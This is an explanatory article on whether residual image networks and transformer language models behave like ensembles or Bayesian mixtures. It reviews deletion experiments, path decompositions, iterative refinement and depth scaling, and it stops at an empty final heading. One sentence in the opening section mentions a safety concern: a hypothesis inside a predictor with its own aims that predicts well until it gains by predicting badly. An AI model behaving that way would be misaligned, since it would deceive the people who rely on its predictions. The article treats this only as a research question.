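# Implicit ensembles in neural networks: residual paths, dropout and the bag of heuristics

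## What would it mean for one network to contain an ensemble?

An implicit ensemble is a set of components inside one trained neural network that, on some accounts, act like a committee of separate models. Researchers have described some image-recognition networks this way because they keep working when a layer is removed. Others have similarly described networks trained with dropout (a method that switches off random parts during training) and language models that do arithmetic by adding up the outputs of many small rules. These descriptions don't settle whether the members are complete predictors that compete for influence, like hypotheses in Bayesian inference, or fragments that are each of little use without the rest. The difference matters to AI safety researchers because some argue that a predictor built as a mixture of hypotheses could give weight to a hypothesis with its own aims,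 which would predict well only until it could gain by predicting badly.

### Networks, logits and the residual stream

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. It runs in steps called *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its parameters, applies a simple nonlinear operation (often setting negative numbers to zero) and passes the result on. Training starts from random parameters. The network makes predictions on examples with known answers, a *loss* measures how far off the predictions are, and *gradient descent* adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each adjustment usually uses only a few examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The loss is computed only from the final output, so no part of the network is scored separately.

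A network that chooses among several answers first gives each one a score, called a *logit*, which can be positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 5 to all three would leave them unchanged.

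In an ordinary network, each layer replaces its input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) proposed blocks that add to it instead. A *residual block* computes y = x + f(x), where x is the block's input and f is a short stack of layers. If f is removed, x still reaches the later blocks. The shortcut that carries x forward adds no parameters.

The transformer, the design behind current language models, is a stack of such blocks. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Attention layers copy information from one position to another, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Both add their output to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last block, the model rescales the stream and multiplies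 it by a matrix to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts these logits into probabilities for the next token (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026).

The final logits are therefore a sum to which every layer contributes. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, write this sum as logits = u₁ + u₂ + …, with one term for the embedding and one for each attention and feed-forward layer. The formula alone does not show that the layers act like a committee. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that each later term depends nonlinearly on the earlier ones, so changing one term alters all those after it. Even a network with no residual blocks fits the same formula, with a coefficient of one on its last layer and zero on all the others.

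### Ensembles and Bayesian mixtures

An *ensemble* in the ordinary sense is a group of separately trained models that pool their predictions. In a typical example, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains five networks of the same design on the same data, each starting from different random weights and seeing the examples in a different random order, then averages their probabilities with equal weight.

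Averaging helps to the extent that the members make different mistakes. Suppose each member's error has variance v. If the errors are independent, the average of M members has error variance v/M. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is rv + (1 − r)v/M. With five members and r = 0.5, that is 0.6v, compared with 0.2v for independent errors, and adding more members can't bring it below 0.5v. The members also have to be good, and making them more varied can make them worse. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained each network on its own random resample of the training data, performance fell. Each resample contained only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the networks' random starting points already provided enough variety.

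A *Bayesian mixture* also averages probabilities, but in unequal shares that change with the evidence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the standard definition. The members are predictors, and a predictor is a rule that gives a probability distribution over the next outcome after every possible sequence of past outcomes. Member i starts with a weight wᵢ, its prior, and the mixture predicts

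P(next | past) = w₁ p₁(next | past) + w₂ p₂(next | past) + …

After each outcome, every weight changes in proportion to the probability its member had given to what happened:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ × pᵢ(what happened) / P(what happened)

The division keeps the total at one. The share a member holds once the data are in is its *posterior weight*.

For example, two hypotheses about a coin start with equal weight. Hypothesis A gives heads a probability of 0.8 on every toss, and hypothesis B gives it 0.4. The coin then lands heads three times.

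| Heads so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Mixture's probability of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0.76 |

The three heads have probability 0.8³ = 0.512 under A and 0.4³ = 0.064 under B. The first is eight times the second, so A's weight rises to 8/9. Tails on the fourth toss would lower it to 8/11, because tails has probability 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B. If every toss had the same probability under both hypotheses, their weights would stay the same no matter how many tosses there were.

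Mixtures appeal to theorists because they come with a guarantee that has a one-line proof. A predictor's log loss is the sum of −log of the probabilities it gave to what happened. Sterkenburg shows that the mixture's total loss can exceed that of member i by at most −log wᵢ, where wᵢ is the member's prior weight, because the mixture's probability is a sum of positive terms, one per member, and is at least as large as any one of them. In the coin example the limit is one bit, even after a million tosses. The mixture gave the three heads a joint probability of 0.288 against A's 0.512, so its loss was about 0.83 bits higher.

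With enough data, Bayesian averaging usually puts most of its weight on a single member, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe it as a soft way of selecting a model, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do better when none of them is right.

Both differ from a weighted sum of features, f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …, although the formulas look almost the same. Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla (2024), in *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble*, point out that the weights in an ensemble are positive, while those in a regression can take either sign. The terms in a weighted sum also don't have to be predictions. A formula for house prices might add an amount per square metre and subtract an amount per kilometre from the nearest station, but the distance to the station is not itself a prediction of the price. The last step of a transformer, in which a matrix multiplies the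 residual stream to give the logits, is this kind of sum.

Adding logits multiplies the corresponding probabilities and rescales the product to sum to one, rather than averaging them. *Spatial Lifting for Dense Prediction* (2026) gives a short derivation. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging to a logical OR, where an outcome stays likely if any member gives it a high probability, and multiplication to a logical AND, where a near-zero probability from one member can make it unlikely.

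### Two things called Bayesian

The word "Bayesian" also appears in a different claim about neural networks, which is about many training runs rather than the inside of any single network.

Networks with the same design, trained from different random parameters, end up computing different functions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) measured how often each function comes up. For each experiment, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks on a two-way classification task, stopping each one when it got every training example right. They counted networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of test examples. They compared these frequencies with an estimate of the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes a particular function, given that it fits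 the training data. The estimate relies on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The two sets of probabilities correlated well, and both favoured simple functions with few errors.

If that holds up, gradient descent behaves roughly like sampling parameters at random and keeping those that fit the data. Later evidence suggests that the resemblance depends on the amount of data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small image classifiers whose parameters could only be +1 or −1. They estimated how well a network chosen at random from those that fit 30, 300 or 600 training images would do on new images. Networks trained by gradient descent did better, but their advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

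None of this shows that a single network contains an ensemble. Each training run produces one function. The functions from a million runs may approximate a posterior distribution, but each network is a single draw from it and need not contain the functions that other runs found. An implicit Bayesian mixture would have to represent several hypotheses at once in one set of parameters and weigh them against each other. The correlation that Mingard and colleagues found could be perfect even if no network in their sample did this.

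### Whole hypotheses, fragments and four tests

A *whole hypothesis* is a predictor that gives a complete probability distribution over outputs for every input. Both coin hypotheses are whole hypotheses, and so is each of the five networks in an ordinary ensemble. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses "complete hypothesis" in nearly this sense. Its "partial hypotheses" are sets of complete ones, such as the claim that a coin lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time.

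A *fragment* is a component that responds only to some inputs, or only nudges some outputs, and is not a usable predictor alone. For example, a component might raise the logit of "Obama" when the current word is "Barack" and otherwise do nothing. Softmax turns any list of logits into probabilities, so this component does produce a distribution, but on nearly every input that distribution is uniform over the vocabulary. In a mixture, which averages probabilities, such a member makes predictions worse. If one member gives an outcome a probability of 0.9 and another splits its probability evenly between two outcomes, their equal average is 0.7. If the two add their logits, the probability stays at 0.9. Networks that add logits can therefore contain any number of parts that contribute nothing most of the time, and there is no particular reason for gradient descent to make each part a complete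 predictor.

Writers who call a single network an "ensemble" tend to know that they are using the word loosely. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, grant that residual networks are "not strict ensembles". How well the word fits a given case depends on four properties of the supposed members.

The first is *scope*, or whether the member predicts on every input. The mixture formula needs a probability from every member at every step. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes "specialists" that forecast at some steps and abstain at others. Crediting an abstaining specialist with the mixture's overall prediction leaves its weight unchanged under log loss, so gaps in coverage do not by themselves rule out a Bayesian mixture. However, a component that shifts two or three logits still doesn't qualify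 as a specialist, because it doesn't give a full forecast when it is active.

*Separability* means that a member of the ensemble can run alone. Separately trained networks can, but a layer from the middle of a transformer may not be able to, because it takes its input from the layers below and much of its output may be useful only to the layers above.

Another criterion is *weighting*, which requires a member's share to follow from its track record. A member can have influence without meeting this criterion, even in a model called a "mixture". *Peirce in the Machine* (Rushing, 2024) distinguishes Bayesian model averaging from the *mixture of experts*, a design that learns specialised experts and relies on whichever seem best suited to the current input's features. Training shapes that choice, but an expert's share can jump from one input to the next without any new evidence about how good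 the expert is.

*Independence* means that a member's errors don't depend on the other members' errors. Joint training works against this, because gradient descent on a single loss for the whole network pushes each part to compensate for the others. Two parts can each make large errors that cancel, so they may predict very well together but badly alone. The variance formula for independent errors doesn't apply to such a pair.

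A very small language model can pass some of the tests and fail others. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, and called them an "ensemble" of one bigram model and several "skip-trigram" models. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current token alone. A skip-trigram model adjusts the odds that token C comes next when the current token is B and some token A came earlier. If we ignore the rescaling step, the network's logits are exactly the sum of a direct path from embedding to logits and one path for each attention head (a unit within the attention layer that does its own copying).

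The direct path does well on scope, since it gives every token in the vocabulary a logit whatever the input. It also does well on separability, because removing the attention layer leaves a working, if crude, predictor. It fails on weighting, because gradient descent sets the size of every term jointly and nothing in the network corresponds to a posterior weight. It also fails on independence. As Elhage and colleagues point out, other parts of the network already predict some of what follows a given token, so after joint training the direct path no longer matches the true bigram statistics and instead predicts what the attention heads miss. On its own, it would be a worse bigram model than one trained for that purpose.

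## Do residual networks behave like ensembles of shallow paths?

In 2016 Veit and colleagues argued that a residual network is more like a large collection of shallow networks that share parts than like one very deep network. During training, the gradient signal travels backwards from the loss, and each layer rescales it. In a deep ordinary network the signal tends to shrink at every step, until the first layers have almost nothing to learn from. This is called the *vanishing gradient problem*. Residual networks seemed to escape it, since researchers had trained them with over a hundred layers and in one case with 1,202. Veit and colleagues proposed that they escape it because their shortcuts let most of the signal bypass much of the network's depth.

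### From three blocks to 2ⁿ paths

Take three residual blocks, f₁, f₂ and f₃, and call the input y₀. Each block adds its output to what it receives:

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁)

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

Data can take eight paths from y₀ to y₃, because at each of the three blocks it either goes through f or takes the shortcut around it. One path skips every block, three pass through a single block, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths. Veit and colleagues call this description of a network as a collection of paths the *unraveled view*. An ordinary network has only one path from layer to layer. One can also trace paths from neuron to neuron, but these all have the same length, whereas the paths through a residual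 network range from zero blocks to n.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues tested whether the paths depend on each other by damaging trained networks and measuring the error. Their main network had 110 layers, mostly in 54 blocks of two layers each. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the training did not prepare it for missing blocks. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG-type network, which has no shortcuts.

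Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block of the residual network, while keeping its shortcut, usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one of the few blocks that lower the resolution of the image representation did modest damage. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images with a thousand classes, gave similar results. Each deletion broke the VGG network's only path but left the residual network with half of its paths, 2⁵³ out of 2⁵⁴.

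They then deleted several blocks at random. The error rose smoothly with the number deleted. With ten blocks gone it was around 20%, compared with about 6% for the intact network, and with twenty gone performance had dropped severely. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, which is 2⁻¹⁰ or about a thousandth. (The paper prints this fraction as roughly 10⁻⁶, which is a mistake.)

Another experiment swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, excluding those that change the resolution. Swapping moves some late processing ahead of early processing and creates paths the network never used in training. The error again rose smoothly as the blocks became more disordered.

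Veit and colleagues took the smooth decline as a sign of ensemble-like behaviour, because an average of many models also gets worse gradually as it loses members. This is a weak test, because any sum of many small terms gets worse gradually as it loses terms, whether or not the terms are predictors.

### Short paths carry most of the gradient

The number of paths that pass through exactly k of n blocks is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), so path lengths cluster around n/2. With 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths pass through between 19 and 35 blocks.

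Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient reaches the input along paths of different lengths. They ran batches of images forward through the whole trained network, then sent the gradient back along one path at a time, through the k blocks on the path and along the shortcut around every other block. They took 1,000 measurements for each length k, and the gradient at the input shrank roughly exponentially with k. They then multiplied the typical gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length to estimate each length's share of the total. By this estimate, almost all of the gradient comes from paths that cross 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), though these make up only 0.45% of all paths.

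This helps to explain the deletion results. Deleting d of n blocks leaves a fraction C(n − d, x)/C(n, x) of the paths that cross x blocks. Deleting ten of 54 blocks therefore leaves about 34% of the paths that cross five blocks, 1.5% of those that cross seventeen and 0.035% of those that cross twenty-seven. The deleted paths are mostly long ones, which contributed little gradient before the deletion.

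As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, which brought the average path length down to 11.5. It reached an error of 5.96%, against 6.10% for the network trained normally, and the difference was not statistically significant. So training does not need the long paths. The experiment did not train paths one by one, however. Every batch went through a working network of 23 blocks that learned together. (Training with randomly missing layers also exists as a method in its own right, called stochastic depth.)

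The balance between short and long paths may change during training. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which paths of length r have a total weight proportional to the number of such paths times βʳ, where β depends on the scale of the network's weights. In a deep network, this total peaks at a path length of β/(1 + β) times the full depth. With a common choice of starting weights, β is below one, so the peak is at less than half the full depth. As training increases the scale, the peak moves to longer paths. The model relies on simplifications that Littwin and Wolf admit are false, although the learned scales in a small 10-layer network did grow as they predicted. They also describe the result as "not a real ensemble" because the paths clearly depend on one another.

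Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, examined how short gradients affect individual blocks. In a two-block network, the first block receives one gradient signal through the shortcut and another through the second block. If the signal through the second block vanishes, the first block isn't trained to produce output useful to the second, and its output serves only as fixed preprocessing. Wu and colleagues called such a network "over-deepened" and suspected that many of the best networks of the time were. They built a shallower, wider network with seventeen blocks, which outperformed a 200-layer residual network on ImageNet.

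### Trading depth for width

If short paths do most of the work, a shallow network with enough of them should match a deep one. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested this by putting several functions side by side in each block, so that a block computes x + f¹(x) + f²(x) + … + fᵏ(x). With n blocks this gives 2ᵏⁿ paths without any extra depth. They compared networks with about 1.7 million parameters each on CIFAR-10:

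| Network | Layers | Functions per block | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original residual network | 110 | 1 | 6.61% |
| Later version with reordered operations | 110 | 1 | 6.37% |
| Multi-residual | 14 | 10 | 6.42% |
| Multi-residual | 8 | 23 | 7.37% |

The 14-layer network nearly matched networks almost eight times as deep, but the 8-layer network did worse despite having more functions in each block. In a second set of comparisons, again with matched parameter counts, an 8-layer network had clearly higher error than a 24-layer one (9.28% against 7.75%), a 20-layer network performed about as well as a 68-layer one, and a 30-layer network had slightly lower error than a 110-layer one (5.89% against 6.02%).

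Abdi and Nahavandi concluded that residual networks behave like ensembles and not like single very deep networks. The second claim is better supported than the first. Ten small functions that read the same input and add their outputs are nearly the same as one function ten times as wide, so the comparison shows that width can replace much of the depth on this task. The result would be the same even if each of the ten functions were useless on its own, and gradient descent trained them jointly in any case.

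### Why the paths do not add up

For the paths to be members of an ensemble in the ordinary sense, the network's output should be their sum or average. It usually isn't, for a reason that Wu and colleagues set out in a few lines. The second block receives the sum y₀ + f₁(y₀). To split its output into one path that skips the first block and another that passes through it, we would need

f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) = f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀))

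This holds if f₂ is linear, but real blocks set negative numbers to zero.

A small example shows the gap. Let the input be 1, let f₁(x) = −2x and let f₂(x) = max(x, 0). The first block turns 1 into 1 − 2 = −1. The second block receives −1, adds max(−1, 0) = 0 and leaves it unchanged, so the network outputs −1. Computed separately, the four paths give:

| Path | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
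| Skip both blocks | 1 | 1 |
| f₁ only | −2 × 1 | −2 |
| f₂ only | max(1, 0) | 1 |
| f₁, then f₂ | max(−2, 0) | 0 |

The paths sum to 0. The path through f₂ alone contributes 1, but in the network f₂ contributes nothing because the first block makes its input negative. If f₂ were linear, the network's output would equal the sum of its paths. With f₂(x) = 3x, for example, both would be −4.

The algebra does allow the output to be written as the input plus one term per block. The three-block network above expands into four terms at the top level, although it has eight paths. Wu and colleagues therefore describe a residual network as an ensemble that grows linearly, not exponentially, with the number of blocks. Even this description overstates the resemblance to an ensemble, because the later terms contain the earlier ones.

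This objection applies less to the gradient measurements than to the deletion results. Once an image has gone through the network, the backward pass is linear, so the gradient at the input is an exact sum over 2ⁿ paths. However, the size of each term depends on which neurons the full network switched on during the forward pass, so a path would not produce the same gradient if it ran alone. Veit and colleagues also added up the sizes of the gradients, which ignores any partial cancellation between gradients that point in different directions.

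### Decompositions that do add up

Later work has looked for terms that do sum to the network's output. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, describe their result as a formula that verifies the ensemble view. They multiply each block's contribution by a number λ, so that a block computes z + λFᵢ(z), and expand the stack of blocks in powers of λ:

R(z) = z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ<ⱼ Fⱼ′(z) Fᵢ(z) + …

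The first term is the input to the stack. The second is a sum of n terms, one for each block acting directly on that input. The third has a term for each of the roughly n²/2 pairs of blocks. The final layer, which produces the logits, is linear apart from a constant, so the logits split up in the same way.

The pair term for blocks i and j contains Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z), which is the effect on block j of a small nudge from block i. A path through both blocks in the unraveled view would compute Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)), so the pair terms are not paths in that sense. Dherin and Munn point this out, and add that the terms beyond pairs are much harder to interpret because they involve higher derivatives.

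The expansion also requires the nudges to be small enough or the blocks smooth enough. In the example above, with the same starting value of 1, it gives 1 − λ − 2λ², which is exact for every λ up to one half. At λ = 1, the setting of an ordinary residual network, it gives −2, but the network outputs −1. The expansion takes its derivative at the starting value, where f₂ is active, so it does not account for the first block switching f₂ off.

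The formula has a practical use in training very deep networks. The number of terms grows exponentially with depth, so the output can grow out of control unless something limits it, usually *batch normalization*, which rescales the activity inside the network. Dherin and Munn found that a plain 100-layer network would not train on CIFAR-10 without it. With λ = 1/n, which turns the sum over single blocks into an average, the network trained and reached 87.5% accuracy. With the larger value λ = 1/√n, it reached 89.0%, the same as with batch normalization. At 1,000 layers the gap was wider, with 81.5% for 1/n and 86.8% for 1/√n. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n may suppress the higher-order terms too much. If so, the terms in which blocks act together are useful, and a plain average over single blocks would lose their contribution.

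*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) uses a generalisation of Taylor expansions to split a nonlinear network with two blocks into four paths from input to output.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, avoided approximation by running every subnetwork of two networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-18 has 8 blocks and therefore 256 subnetworks, and ResNet-34 has 16 blocks and 65,536. They first tried adding or averaging the subnetworks' logits. For ResNet-18, the average picked the same class as the full network on 0.6% of images. For ResNet-34, no simple combination agreed with the full network on more than 2.5% of images. Even after they rescaled each sum or average by the best possible factor, the remaining error was 88% to 96% as large as the full network's logits.

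They then calculated what each set of blocks contributes beyond all its smaller subsets. In the small example, it works like this:

| Active blocks | Output of the subnetwork | Contribution beyond smaller sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| f₁ | −1 | −2 |
| f₂ | 2 | 1 |
| f₁ and f₂ | −1 | −1 |

The last contribution is the output with both blocks active (−1) minus the sum of the three contributions above it (0). The last column now sums to −1, the correct output. The same method recovers the logits of any network exactly, but its terms are interactions between blocks, and one cannot run an interaction on an image to get a prediction.

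In ResNet-18, the largest share of the total (measured by squared size) came from interactions among five blocks, and sets of up to three blocks accounted for only about 14%. In ResNet-34, the largest share came from interactions among ten blocks. Yan and colleagues conclude that short paths through a network do not make its computation a sum of simple, shallow contributions. Shrinking every block's output increases the share from smaller sets, but it also changes the predictions. With block outputs at 80% of their normal size, ResNet-18's predictions matched the originals on 73% of images, and at half size on only 5%.

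These figures need careful interpretation because redundancy can also produce large interactions. Suppose a network gives the right answer as long as at least one of its eight blocks is active. It could lose any seven, yet this method would assign every possible set of blocks a contribution of +1 or −1, and the total would peak at sets of four because these are the most numerous. Finding high-order interactions therefore doesn't contradict the finding that networks survive deletions. But this kind of redundancy can't explain the whole pattern, since in both real networks the average interaction also grew stronger as the sets got larger. Whether or not redundancy explains part of the interactions, the simple sums and averages that an ordinary ensemble uses still failed.

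### Blocks that refine one estimate

Within months, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) offered a different reading of the same experiments in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They argued that a block can keep working inside so many different subnetworks because the kind of input it receives doesn't change much from one to the next. A residual network for images consists of a few *stages*, each keeping the representation at a fixed size. On their account, the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and later blocks improve the estimate without changing what the features represent.

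This explains the damage experiments without treating the network as an ensemble. When a block is removed, the next one receives a noisier version of its usual input but can still function. Swapping blocks does limited harm because all the blocks within a stage work on the same features. Removing a block that changes the resolution does more harm because that block starts a new representation.

Greff and colleagues formalised the idea by requiring each block's value for a feature to be right on average, with errors that shrink towards the end of the stage. They tested this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. In the first three of the four stages, the average error was close to zero and its spread fell from block to block. In the last stage, the earlier blocks gave values that were too low. The falling spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because they define a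 feature's target as the value it converges to within the stage, and even a random walk gets closer to its own end point. The near-zero average is more informative, since blocks could easily have shifted features in a consistent direction.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made the idea more precise by looking at the loss. If a block changes the representation h by a small amount F(h), the loss changes by approximately F(h) · ∂L/∂h. Training lowers the loss, so it should favour blocks whose output points against the gradient. Each block then acts like a small step of gradient descent on the representation of one image, rather than on the network's parameters. As expected, the cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative throughout in four kinds of residual network, and more so in later blocks. But in the last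 block of a 110-layer network it was only about −0.1, where −1 would mean that the output pointed directly against the gradient.

In two of the four networks, the first block changed the representation by up to twice its original size, and removing it was catastrophic. Removing most of the later blocks did very little. Counting paths doesn't easily explain this difference, because deleting any single block removes exactly half of all paths, with the same mix of lengths. If the surviving paths kept the network working, it shouldn't matter which block is removed, so the difference has to come from what each block computes.

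Jastrzębski and colleagues also attached the final classifier after each block in the last stage and found that accuracy rose gradually. Much of the gain came from borderline images, where a change of less than 10 percentage points in probability would switch the answer between right and wrong. The next block corrected a good share of these. When they ran the last block of a 110-layer network for twenty extra steps, with its output scaled down, accuracy on the roughly 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. Without the scaling, the network's activations exploded.

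That explosion suggests a limit to the comparison with iterative methods, which normally settle on an answer and stay there. Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024) examined this limit in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?* In six 101-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, each stage approached its final estimate smoothly, as the refinement reading predicts. But in a toy problem with a known answer, repeating the last block made the network overshoot the correct answer. They concluded that ordinary training doesn't produce a convergent procedure. Forcing the blocks to converge made performance worse. Blocks therefore seem to improve a shared estimate, but in a fixed number of steps that gradient descent has fitted to one another.

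Refinement and ensembling can overlap. Jastrzębski and colleagues compare refinement in residual networks to *gradient boosting*, which builds an ensemble one member at a time and trains each new member to correct the remaining error of the earlier ones combined. A late member is therefore usually a poor predictor without the earlier ones. If residual networks resemble any kind of ensemble, this kind fits the evidence better than a set of models that each make a full prediction on their own.

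### Paths, subnetworks and the four tests

How well a residual network meets the criteria of scope, separability, weighting and independence depends on what we count as a member of the ensemble. The two main candidates are a single path through the network and a subnetwork with some blocks removed.

Both meet the scope criterion, at least formally, because each can take any image and produce a full list of logits, unlike a narrow rule, which applies only to some inputs.

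Residual networks differ from ordinary ensembles in how well their parts work separately. A subnetwork of 44 blocks can run alone and gets about 80% of CIFAR-10 images right, but nobody in these experiments ran a single path as a classifier. Veit and colleagues isolated paths only on the backward pass, after the whole network had processed the image. There is little reason to expect a single path to classify well, because each block learned to work on the sum of the input and all earlier blocks' outputs, and a path passes it only one block's output. The subnetworks that do work alone are mostly large pieces of the original network. They are whole hypotheses in that they give complete predictions, but the full network does not compute its output by combining those predictions, as the failure of Yan and colleagues' averages shows.

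A Bayesian mixture weights its members by how well they have predicted the data, and nothing in a residual network does this. In the backward pass, a path's share of the gradient depends largely on its length, because every extra block weakens the gradient. A short path would therefore carry more gradient than a long one even if it predicted worse. In the forward pass, Yan and colleagues found that most images share a core of influential interactions, but that the most influential ones vary somewhat with the image and its class. They compare this to a mixture of experts, where the weights also depend on the input rather than on how well each expert has predicted before.

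The paths differ most clearly from an ensemble in that they are not independent. Each block lies on half of all paths, so a faulty block affects half of them. In a 54-block network, two paths chosen at random share 13.5 blocks on average, out of about 27 on each. Veit and colleagues were right that removing a single block usually does little damage, but the paths could still make the same mistakes. Their blocks are trained on one shared loss, and the borderline images suggest that later blocks learn to correct the errors of earlier ones, which makes the blocks' errors depend on each other.

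## Do the layers of language models average out each other's errors?

Language models use the same additive blocks as residual image networks, and they also tolerate damage to most of their layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swaps did less harm than deletions. However, deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models.

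Lad and colleagues suspected that language models, like image networks, contain ensembles of shallow subnetworks. They proposed that the layers work in four stages: early layers join tokens into words and names, later ones build up features of meaning, a third stage of "prediction ensembling" turns these features into candidate next tokens, and the last layers remove what is left over. To look for ensembling, they trained simple classifiers to predict from the activity of 32 neurons whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one, so the information is spread over many neurons. But the classifiers combined the neurons' signals, so the test doesn't show that the model itself does so.

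### Three ways to use depth

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) asked how much a language model's loss falls as the model gets deeper. They compared three explanations of what the extra layers do.

One account is that layers build levels of abstraction, for example from grammar to meaning to reasoning. Simple inputs should then need few layers, and a deeper model should keep the early levels of a shallower one and add new levels on top. A second account is that layers take small steps along a smooth path from input to output, much as a computer simulates a moving planet in short time steps. More layers would mean shorter steps that follow the path more closely. A third account is that many layers estimate the same overall change, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel when the layers' outputs are added.

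The averaging account makes a precise prediction. Suppose the hidden state (the vector in the residual stream at one token) has to change by a total of F, and the network has n layers. Each layer adds (F + eᵢ)/n, where eᵢ is its error. Together they add

F + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

If the n errors are independent, each with mean zero and variance v, their average has variance v/n, as in an ordinary ensemble. The typical size of the remaining error is the square root of this variance, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

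Near its lowest point, a smooth loss curve is shaped like a parabola, so an error of size d raises the loss by roughly a constant times d². If n layers made independent errors, averaging would shrink d in proportion to 1/√n, and the loss caused by limited depth would be proportional to 1/n. Four times as many layers would halve the error and cut this part of the loss to a quarter. But if all the layers made the same error, the sum would contain that error in full and extra layers wouldn't help.

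A smooth path gives a different loss term, about 1/n³, if the errors of its n steps are independent. Each straight step of length 1/n misses the curve by about 1/n², so the n errors add up to about √n × 1/n², or 1/n^1.5. The loss term is the square of this sum.

| | Smooth path | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Change per layer in deeper models | Smaller | Smaller |
| Directions of neighbouring updates | Nearly the same | Nearly unrelated |
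| Loss due to limited depth, after full training | 1/n³ | 1/n |

### Angles and losses in trained models

Liu and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia models and measured the angle by which each layer turned the hidden state. In a 24-layer model, the first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees, and the layers in between by roughly 26 degrees each. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4% hardly changed in the middle layers, and those they checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, each middle layer turned the state less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models behaved similarly, though the two groups of tokens were harder to tell apart in OPT.

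These results count against the idea that each layer adds a new level of abstraction, since few tokens finished early and deeper models did not repeat the early steps of shallower ones. But the angle measures only how much a layer changes the state, so twenty-two layers that perform different functions could all turn it by the same amount.

Liu and colleagues compared the directions of neighbouring layers' updates to test whether the layers average out each other's errors or follow a smooth path. On a smooth path, each layer's update should point in nearly the same direction as the next. In the language models, neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated.

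They also fitted a formula to the losses of models from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how loss depends on model size and data. The formula has separate terms for width (the length of the hidden state), depth and data:

loss = a/widthᵖ + b/depthᵠ + c/dataʳ + constant

Liu and colleagues left out the 40 points with the highest losses and fitted the remaining 203, which gave a depth exponent q of 1.2 ± 0.3. When they counted only the layers between the first and the last, q was 1.1 ± 0.2. Averaging predicts 1 and a smooth path predicts 3, so the fit clearly favours averaging, though it is less decisive about the exact value. They assumed the formula rather than deriving it, and the wider Chinchilla models were usually also deeper, which makes the effects of width and depth hard to separate.

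### Students and teachers

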